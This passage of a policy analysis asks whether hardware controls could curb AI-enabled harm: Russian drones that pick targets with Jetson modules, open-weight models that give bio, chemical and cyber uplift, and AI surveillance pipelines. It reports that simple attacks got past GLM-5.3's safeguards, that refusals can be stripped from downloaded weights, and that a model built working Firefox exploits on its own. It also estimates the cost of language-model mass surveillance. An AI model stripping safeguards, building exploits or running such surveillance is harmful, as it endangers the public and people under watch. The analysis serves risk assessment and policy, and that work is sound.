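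Ukrainian investigators told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, its software picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from the investigation. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules in the wreckage. The data was unencrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the code showing which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

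The missing antennas and the radio silence suggest that nobody was steering, but they would also fit an older kind of drone that flies to set coordinates. The code is stronger evidence, since that kind of drone wouldn't need a list of objects. However, the only public evidence of what the code contained is the word of Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters did photograph the modules in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules were Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. The presence of the modules is therefore close to certain, and software probably chose the target on 6 July.

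Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Earlier deaths may have gone untraced, since CSIS had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U.

The drone didn't get round a building, so it seems to have failed at flying rather than at recognition. People had chosen the petrol station beforehand, and local air defence officials say Russia was deliberately testing these drones on civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. Requiring a person to approve the final target wouldn't have stopped an operator who wanted to hit a petrol station.

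### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has given much the same answer each time. In 2025 it told Tom's Hardware that Jetson Orin modules are consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups, and are not available in Russia. It also said it would cut off any distributor found breaking US export controls. In an August 2026 statement, which HotHardware prints in full, Nvidia added that many resellers offer used Jetsons and that "we cannot track products after they are sold". It promised "appropriate action" if a customer breaks the rules.

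The statement plausibly describes the modules on sale now. But it also means that Nvidia can threaten only the customers it knows about, and a used module may have had several owners.

### Kyiv since September

In late 2026 Russia was sending jet-powered drones over Kyiv in daylight. Kryzhanivska reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck the city on 2 December. She also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones aimed at Kyiv in 48 hours. Luzghin thinks Russia is using the city to calibrate its camera guidance, though the count alone can't confirm this.

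Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on military technology, says that drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*). According to his explanation in a Financial Times report, summarised in *Росія дедалі частіше б'є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), a jammed drone running the standard program keeps looking for a target while it has fuel, but one running another program hits anything. If he is right, a jammer that protects one building may send the drone into another.

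People still fly many of these drones. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a strike on a Kyiv business centre, which Russia publicised on 29 September with footage from the attacking drone. According to Beskrestnov, a second drone circled nearly three kilometres above and relayed the signal. Both carried mesh radios, which pass data from one aircraft to the next until it reaches the operator. A precise hit in a jammed city therefore does not by itself show that AI chose the target.

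### Weapons in which a person picks the target

Ukrainian troops use drones that lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres by themselves, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law develops such technology, and *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) shows a human operator with one of its drones at a test site. In August 2026 Meduza wrote that neither side had yet used machine vision on a large scale in attacks except to finish the approach to a target that a person had chosen.

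Some systems fall in between. People planned the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian aircraft. If the radio link failed, AI took over the search and the strike, according to Ukrainian statements in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told the BBC that a soldier will eventually press a button in an app and leave the rest to the drone. Ukraine is already testing AI that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

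A control on hardware would affect these weapons as well as the Russian ones. Kramer reports that some experts want to require AI in future weapons, because an unguided shell or bomb can't identify what it is about to hit. Others, including the Red Cross, strongly oppose weapons that attack without a human decision. A chip limit couldn't satisfy both groups, because it would remove AI guidance along with the ability to attack autonomously.

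### How often they hit

Good public figures on hit rates are scarce. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine's Bulava drone hit all five of its targets in a trial in Donetsk, despite camouflage and heavy jamming. Five launches are too few to establish much, because a drone that hits only 55% of the time would still hit all five targets in about one in twenty five-launch trials.

Two figures of 80% are also easy to misread. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gives 80% as the hit rate that new drones could achieve if they worked as hoped. In *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026), 80% is the share of those drones that Ukraine's defences intercept, which does not measure how well the drones' guidance works.

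Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that even a 25% error rate wouldn't matter much to an attacker with plenty of drones. If each drone that gets through succeeds 75% of the time and the failures are independent, two drones have a 94% chance of at least one hit, and three have a 98% chance. But drones that run the same software may all make the same mistake, so sending more of them may help less than these figures suggest. More drones also mean more errors that could harm people on the ground. If a hundred get through, about 25 will miss or hit the wrong thing.

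### Why a cap on general AI ability would miss these weapons

Proposals to limit powerful AI often set thresholds for training compute, model size or test scores. The software in these weapons would fall below any such threshold. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, described the system that killed the three people in Zaporizhzhia as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The system doesn't need to write, reason or hold a conversation, and a small object detector uses only a tiny part of a Jetson module's processing speed.

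CSIS reaches a similar conclusion from Russia's strategy. Russia makes little attempt to compete in frontier AI and concentrates on narrow uses, though it does adapt open-weight language models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military work. A limit on general models might therefore affect military planning or office software, but the guidance inside the drone would keep working. Whether cloud models should direct drones is a separate dispute.

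A cap on the chip's speed would work somewhat better, because it could push weapon makers from Jetson modules to simpler boards. Based on Molfar's account, those boards would still support navigation and terminal guidance but would make recognition harder, though not necessarily impossible.

### Whether other parts are easier to restrict

A self-guided drone needs other parts besides an AI module. CSIS examined the origins of 705 processors, memory units, sensors and other AI-related parts from Russian unmanned systems. Companies based in the United States supplied 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors, while China supplied less than 9% of the total. But the V2U's motor, servomotors, speed controllers and GPS module all came from China, according to UNITED24 Media. The United States therefore has more influence over the makers of a drone's computer than over the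 makers of its motor.

The table compares the main candidates. The last two columns are judgements about each part's function and market.

| Part | Example in a Russian weapon | What the weapon loses without it | Lawful buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI module | Jetson Orin in the V2U, S-71M and Molniya | Mostly recognition | Students, robotics firms |
| Ordinary camera | Honpho camera in the Geran-4 | Navigation and guidance by sight | Almost everyone |
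| Thermal imager | Reported in the MS001 | Most of its vision at night | Firefighters, building inspectors, hunters |
| Anti-jam antenna | Reported in the MS001 | Reliable satellite navigation under jamming | Mainly armed forces, aviation and shipping |
| Motors and servomotors | Chinese parts in the V2U | Controlled flight | Hobbyists and every drone maker |
| Mesh radio | Chinese XK-F358 in long-range drones | Remote piloting at long range | Industry and emergency services |

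Cameras and motors are poor candidates for control because they have many lawful buyers. Thermal imagers and anti-jam antennas look better, since sellers could check their fewer customers more carefully. But restricting thermal imagers would do little to hinder daylight raids like those on Kyiv. Restricting anti-jam antennas or radios could even encourage on-board AI, because a drone that can't rely on satellites or a pilot needs a camera and a computer more.

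Russia's loss of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, suggests roughly how long such a restriction lasts. Russian forces controlled drones through unauthorised terminals until SpaceX blocked them in early February 2026, according to Moroziuk. Russia turned to mesh radios, and by late September it was showing off footage from a drone steered into a building in Kyiv. The block seems to have prevented this kind of attack for some months. SpaceX could impose it because every terminal depends on the company's satellites, whereas a camera, a motor or a Jetson module keeps working without its maker.

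## Whether local models help people develop weapons

AI can also help someone make a weapon that contains no AI. A person might ask a language model for advice on a biological or chemical weapon, or have it write software that breaks into computers. One copy of a model is enough for this, so the risk depends on what information the model contains, whether it provides that information on request, and what else the person needs.

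### Safeguards on hosted and downloaded models

The provider of a hosted model can make it harder to get this kind of help by asking for identity and payment details, screening questions and answers, keeping logs and banning accounts. It can also tighten these measures for its riskiest models. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper presenting a test of how models respond to dangerous biology requests, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known kinds of biological weapon. Google took precautions with Gemini 3 Pro, although it judged that the model was below its critical level for such weapons.

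A downloaded model's only safeguards are those its developer trained into it, such as refusals, and the gaps the developer left in its knowledge. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

Many open models rarely refuse dangerous requests in the first place. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American developer Reflection gave 398 high-risk biology requests to its open-weight model Beam and 12 other open models. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten each refused at most 35.9%. The test counts wrong answers as help, so it measures how often models comply, not how dangerous their answers are. All 13 models answered at least 97% of 144 harmless biology questions, so the stricter models lost little usefulness.

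In a study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with those of Anthropic's Claude models. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks didn't work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so other testers should check the size of this gap.

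### What open models know about biology

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained one version further on biology and another on hacking exercises. They then compared both versions with o3, one of OpenAI's leading hosted models at the time.

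The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The hacking version scored below o3, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

The altered gpt-oss was generally the best open model at biology, though often by small margins. This comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the team didn't give the other models the same extra training. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model fell short of "High" capability, OpenAI's label for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

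Other developers have also asked whether a release adds much to what people can already download. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Meta's coding model performed at or below the level of similar open models, including gpt-oss-120b, and judged that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. Reflection reached a similar conclusion about Beam. Wallace and colleagues warn, however, that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up.

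Models' scores have risen a lot. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems. The leading model originally scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering in their own fields, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). In Reflection's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on the text-only questions, where experts scored 21.1%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ.

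Models that run on a gaming PC can now have this kind of knowledge. Reflection also used the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. A score of 31% is higher than the median biologist's score on questions matched to their own expertise. All 13 open models scored between 48.3% and 61%, including Muse Glimmer, which can run on a single gaming card.

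The larger models need more expensive machines. This table shows how much memory their weights would take up at 4 bits per weight, not counting working memory.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | A machine that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | Gaming PC with an RTX 5090 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | Laptop or DGX Spark with 128 GB |
| Beam | 501 billion | 251 GB | Apple desktop with 512 GB |
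| GLM-5.3 | About 743 billion | 372 GB | Apple desktop with 512 GB |

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse requests doesn't remove the knowledge it would use to answer them. Developers can instead filter the training data to try to keep the model from learning that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Models of this size would fit on a recent phone.

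The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the text in the main stage of training. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

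The team then tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones, and no better than chance when they couldn't compare multiple-choice options, though their general knowledge didn't suffer. The team also tried to teach them the missing material using about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier defences usually fail within a few hundred. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, far less computing than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker would have, so a well-funded group might still succeed.

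The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer, so filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the passage doesn't gain much from the model. That argument is less convincing if the passage is too technical for the person to understand without help. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes dangerous topics, helped with this problem, but no defence worked when the team combined both kinds of attack.

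Lighter filtering seems to do little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that cut. Reflection filtered Beam's training data for personal details and sexual content, but postponed filtering for particular harms until future models. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen test, although four others were within a point of it.

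### Specialised biology models

Some AI models predict what DNA or protein sequences do, or propose new ones. These models can help people design medicines but might also help someone alter a pathogen.

Many of these models are small. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, has a version with 7 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, so they fit on one gaming graphics card. The open version of ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, has only 1.4 billion.

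Both developers left some dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences and sequences linked to the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. These omissions are useful, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that users can partly restore filtered abilities in DNA models, and that nobody can enforce safeguards once the weights are public.

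People need some training in biology to use a local model well for weapons development, so such a model probably matters more to experts than to novices. A hardware limit would be a poor way to stop either group because it would have to rule out ordinary gaming cards.

### Whether advice is enough in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was better than 94% of virology experts at answering troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI. This doesn't show that a novice with o3 could do the laboratory work.

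Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without an instructor or a written protocol.

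Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the team tracked. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much of the work was physical and easier to learn by watching.

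AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

Results for planning are mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past trials, including one from 2024 in which AI gave 15 small teams no significant advantage. In a later trial, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70.

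Reflection ran a small trial in which 20 people without science backgrounds had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a past pandemic virus. Ten used the open model Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. An expert gave 17 of the 20 plans a zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, mostly because one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial does not establish this because no group worked without AI. The average also understates the importance of the one high score, since a biological attack might need only one success.

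The laboratory trial supports the view that skill and materials are the bottleneck, at least for novices. Given how far local models lag behind the most capable ones, a gaming PC in late 2026 can probably run models about as good as those in the mid-2025 trial. If so, local models would give a novice only modest help with laboratory work.

AI advice is more worrying when it goes to people who already have laboratory training, because they may lack only specialised knowledge. These trials didn't test whether AI helps such people in a laboratory. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. Lack of laboratory skill seems to be a barrier today, but it would be risky to assume that it will remain one.

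There is less evidence on chemical weapons. Reflection gave the open models 408 multiple-choice questions on related chemistry, and they scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. These scores show that the models have some relevant knowledge, but not whether it would help anyone make a weapon.

### Cyber weapons

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and a model can do much of the work itself. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox web browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in the browser's public code before the updated version reaches users. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw it repairs.

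Epoch AI gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information public by that version's release date, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It first told the model to look for unshipped fixes, then let it work alone. The task was to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

GLM 5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using about $1,000 of computing for each. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, reports that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. Every attack also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about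 $100,000 and failed, so the result may not apply to other well-defended software.

A year earlier, the altered gpt-oss couldn't complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The tests differ, but open models have clearly become much better at hacking. Closed models can also do this kind of work. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

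GLM-5.3 is far too large for a gaming PC. The Apple desktop could hold a compressed copy, but would probably take much longer than a server to finish such a job. An attacker would find it easier to rent a server for a couple of days. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-flash, needs a GPU costing roughly $6,000 or a Mac with 256 gigabytes of memory, according to the personal blog post *a year to fix security*. The smaller model may be about as good at hacking as the full one, or slightly worse, but this is the post's guess and is not based on test results.

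Attackers are already interested in open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it is to get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

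### Hardware, weights or materials

The best way to control biological and chemical weapons is to control their materials, because an attacker needs them whether the advice comes from a local model, a hosted one or a textbook. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and the sequences they request, and governments already restrict trade in many chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention. These checks need to improve as models do. Reflection tested whether the open models could get DNA orders past screening software, and the best one averaged 46.2%. Nobody ordered any DNA, so the score doesn't show that a real seller would have failed to flag the order.

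The model's weights are the next best point of control, but only before release. Developers can filter the training data, test the model as an attacker would, and decide not to publish it. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because a model that is good at repairing software must also be able to recognize its flaws.

Cyber weapons require no scarce materials that could be controlled, so the decision to publish the weights matters most. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 software flaws before attackers had a similar model, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, but it still published them. Once weights are public, the most useful response is to deliver security fixes to users faster.

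Hardware is the weakest point of control for all three kinds of weapon. A gaming card can already run models that score at expert level on biology tests, and someone who needs a bigger model can rent a server. Cloud companies could check who rents their servers, but they would have trouble telling an attacker from a defender, since both may ask a model to find flaws in the same software.

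## Which parts of mass surveillance run on the device

Mass surveillance takes several steps, which can run on different machines. A control on cameras or phones can affect only the steps that run on those devices.

### The steps

In this table, a local server is a computer near the cameras, for example in a police van.

| Step | What happens | Where it usually runs | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | A camera takes pictures, or a phone or network records messages | Camera, phone or network | The sensor has to be where people are |
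| Detection | Software finds faces or vehicles in the picture | Camera or local server | It takes little computing and removes empty footage |
| Making a template or reading a plate | Software turns a face into numbers, or a plate into text | Camera, local server or data centre | The choice depends on power and network costs |
| Matching | Software compares the result with a list | Local server or data centre | The list is sensitive and changes often |
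| Storing | A database keeps the records | Data centre | Thieves can steal a camera, and its storage is small |
| Joining | Software links records about the same person | Data centre | The records come from many places |
| Searching | An officer or analyst looks someone up | Data centre, reached from a laptop or phone | The search needs the joined records |

A face template is a list of numbers computed from an image of a face. Two images of the same person should produce similar templates, so software can compare faces by measuring how close their templates are. A common format has 512 numbers of 4 bytes each, or about 2 kilobytes.

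Making templates, like detection, takes little computing. Even a large face-recognition model needs about 25 billion operations per face, so a camera that processes 1,000 faces an hour would average less than 0.01 TOPS.

Matching faces also takes little computing power. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. At 2 kilobytes each, their templates would take up 33 gigabytes, which fits in a Jetson AGX Thor. Comparing 1,000 faces an hour with all of them would take about 0.005 TOPS. Police could therefore put the whole database in a roadside box. But a thief could steal the box, every copy would need updating, and a longer list produces more false matches.

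### How much local processing saves

If a city has 10,000 cameras that each stream video at 4 megabits per second, the central system has to receive 40 gigabits per second.

Now suppose each camera finds 1,000 faces an hour and sends only their templates:

10,000 cameras × 1,000 templates × 2 kilobytes = 20 gigabytes per hour, or about 44 megabits per second

Sending templates takes 900 times less bandwidth than sending video, and an ordinary home broadband connection could carry them. Storage shrinks by the same factor, from about 13,000 terabytes for a month of video to about 14 for a month of templates, which would fit on one large hard drive.

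A real system would probably save less, because officers usually want to see a face before they act on a match. Adding a 20-kilobyte picture to each template would raise the traffic to about 490 megabits per second, which is still about 80 times less than sending full video.

Local processing therefore makes mass surveillance much cheaper, but a city that can afford fast connections can do without it.

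### When local processing protects privacy

In the example above, the operator can follow people around the city even though no images leave the cameras. Anyone with the same software and a photograph of someone can compute a template and search for it in the records. This contradicts the argument some people make that local processing protects privacy by keeping images on the device.

A camera that only counts people could use the same chip as a surveillance camera, so whether the chip contributes to mass surveillance depends on what data the device sends about people and how long anyone keeps it.

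### Police live facial recognition

British police use live facial recognition to look for people on a watchlist. Dorset Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains the procedure. Officers finish the watchlist no more than 24 hours before an operation. The software makes a template from each photograph on the list, then makes templates of people who walk past the camera and compares the two sets. If two templates are similar enough, the system shows both pictures to an operator, and officers decide whether to stop the person.

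The system can apparently match faces without the force's central computers. When it can't connect to the force's network, Dorset officers load the watchlist from an encrypted memory stick.

Ordinary security cameras often don't suit this job. Dorset Police want cameras mounted much lower than usual to capture faces from the front, and say that a typical 2-megapixel camera can cover only three or four people side by side. To scan a whole city this way, an operator would have to move or add many cameras, whatever chips they contained.

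The system immediately deletes the template of anyone who doesn't match. If someone does match, Dorset Police delete their biometric data within 24 hours of the end of the operation. They can keep the video for up to 31 days, or longer if they need it for an investigation. While they have the video, someone could recompute the deleted templates from it.

Police also use facial recognition on recorded images, under separate rules. According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), forces run more than 25,000 searches a month on the national database, using pictures from sources such as security cameras, phones and video doorbells. Deleting templates from the live system doesn't prevent these searches.

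In independent tests, the live system had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist. It also makes few false matches. In the same tests, the chance of a false alert was at worst 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the list. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports a much lower rate in practice in London, with 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year.

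Most people scanned by live facial recognition are of no interest to the police. In a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests as a result, about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) calls the technology a mass surveillance tool because it scans so many people.

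Deletion makes this system far less intrusive than one that keeps a record of everyone, but the hardware doesn't guarantee deletion. Templates for three million faces would take up only 6 gigabytes, so a force could keep a year's worth on a memory stick if its software and rules allowed. The government is also paying to triple the number of facial recognition vans and plans a law on their use, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

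### Number-plate networks

Operators of number-plate cameras in the United States keep records of everyone, and much of the processing happens in the cloud. Flock Safety is the largest supplier. Toohey (2026), in *License plate cameras scan 20 billion vehicles a month*, reports that more than 100,000 cameras nationwide, mostly Flock's, make about 20 billion scans a month.

A Flock camera takes about six to 12 photos of each passing vehicle, according to a ZDNET article reposted by beSpacific. It sends them over the mobile phone network, and Flock Safety says in a brochure that cloud software then reads the plate. The software also records features such as colour and make, so police can search for a vehicle without knowing its plate number.

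Limited power may be one reason for this design. Flock cameras can run on solar panels, which leaves little power for heavy computing. When the group CEHRP (2022) took apart an older Flock camera, it found a rechargeable battery, a mobile modem and a small computer module.

Sending stills also needs less bandwidth than sending video. At 20 billion scans a month, each reader scans an average of about 270 vehicles an hour. If each still is 200 kilobytes, a camera sends 0.7 to 1.5 megabits per second, compared with 4 megabits per second for the video stream in the earlier example. A ban on AI chips in cameras would barely affect such a network.

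Most of the surveillance power comes from keeping and sharing the records. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) sets a default storage period of 30 days and lets customers choose which other customers can see their data. Thousands of agencies search the shared database, according to *One Camera Network, Thousands of Police Logins* (2026) from the campaign site DeFlock The USA. Records from networked cameras can show where a vehicle has been over days or weeks, as Seets explains in *What We Know* (2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center.

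Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025. Seets also notes several investigations into police officers who allegedly used the system for stalking or other misconduct. A person searching for a former partner uses the same database as a detective searching for a stolen car, so the quality of the camera chips would not affect this abuse.

One advantage of a central database over separate local ones is that the company can log every search. Flock records the user, the time, the stated purpose and the plate, but these logs help only if someone reads them. The website HaveIBeenFlocked has compiled 4.6 million plate records from about 242 million searches, and drivers can check whether their plates are among them, according to CBS News' *Has your license plate been tracked by Flock cameras?*. Flock announced new storage defaults and review tools in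 August 2026, but many of the changes depend on customers to enforce them, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*.

### Scanning on phones

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company that carries it can't scan it on the way. Software on the phone could still check the message before encrypting it or after decrypting it, which is called client-side scanning.

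Apple announced a related plan in 2021, for photos rather than messages. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, an iPhone would have computed the photo's digital fingerprint and compared it with a list of fingerprints of known child abuse images. The phone would have sent Apple the encrypted result, and Apple could have examined the matching images only once an account had about 30 of them. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to a post linked in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025).

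Apple did introduce Communication Safety, which checks pictures that children send or receive for nudity. It also scans images on the phone, and it warns the child when it finds nudity. Unlike the abandoned design, it doesn't report what it finds to Apple.

People disagree about whether scanning for known images protects privacy. A group of cryptography and security researchers concluded in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, according to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language guide to the EU's negotiations. The guide also cites the child protection group IWF, which says matching known images works and preserves privacy. IWF has a reasonable case if the list used for matching stays limited to those images. But a phone's owner usually can't check what an encrypted list contains, and whoever controls the list could add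 other material.

The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that would have covered encrypted messages. Negotiators had provisionally excluded those messages by late November 2026, according to the English version of the guide *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The law would probably not cover scanning on the device either, though the final text could still change.

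The remaining dispute is about messages without end-to-end encryption, which companies can scan on their own servers. A temporary regulation allows them to scan voluntarily until 3 April 2028. The European Parliament wants to permit scanning only of specific users and only with a judge's approval, but the Commission and the member states' governments disagree, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. At least nine governments also want to let companies look for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes.

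Those extra searches are harder than finding a known image, which software can do by comparing fingerprints. Judging a new picture or a conversation requires an AI model, which will sometimes be wrong. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. The next negotiating session is due on 8 December.

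A limit on phone chips would do little to prevent client-side scanning. Fingerprinting a photo takes very little computing, and the company that controls the phone's operating system can add scanning software in an update.

### Language models that read bulk data

Governments have long been able to collect more messages and records than their staff could read, but language models can now do much of the reading. According to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, US surveillance law developed when people had to review the data. The issue became urgent in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

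Mass surveillance can use commercial data as well as data from cameras and wiretaps. Companies called data brokers sell personal data collected for advertising and other commercial purposes, and Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) warn in *Mind the Gap* that this data can also serve military surveillance and targeting. Ordinary database software can already sort location records, so language models add most when the data is text or speech.

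Suppose the messages, emails and transcribed calls of each person in a population of one million come to 5,000 tokens a day. The hardware would have to process roughly 5 billion tokens a day, or about 58,000 per second. Reading the same text at 250 words a minute would take about 31,000 people working eight-hour days.

When a model reads text, it can process many tokens each time it goes through its weights. The limit is then usually arithmetic speed, and each token takes about two operations per weight:

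tokens read per second = operations per second ÷ (2 × number of weights)

If an RTX 5090 sustains 100 trillion operations per second, it would process about 1,560 tokens per second with a 32-billion-weight model. About 37 cards could then keep up with the whole population, at a cost of about $185,000 if each complete computer costs $5,000. A 4-billion-weight model would need only five cards, though it would miss more and make more mistakes. An operator could also run the small model on everything and use one more card to check the most suspicious 1% with the larger model.

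These figures leave out busy hours and the time the model takes to write its answers. But even if the true number of cards is several times higher, reading one day's text from a million people would take a room of computers rather than a data centre.

Rereading each person's last 30 days of text every day, to find patterns over time, would take about 30 times as much computing as reading each day's text once, or roughly 1,100 cards per million people instead of 37. A country of 60 million would need about 2,200 cards for the single daily reading and 67,000 for the 30-day rereading, and either would require a data centre.

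Getting the text may be harder than processing it. The operator needs access to a phone network, an email provider or another large source, and end-to-end encryption prevents the operator from reading many messages unless someone compromises the devices.

Errors also create work. If 100 people in the million are planning a serious crime and the model wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, investigators will have to rule out about 10,000 innocent people. This makes the method inefficient for a police force that has to justify its actions, but a government that wants to intimidate its critics may not mind the errors.

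### The steps that a hardware control could reach

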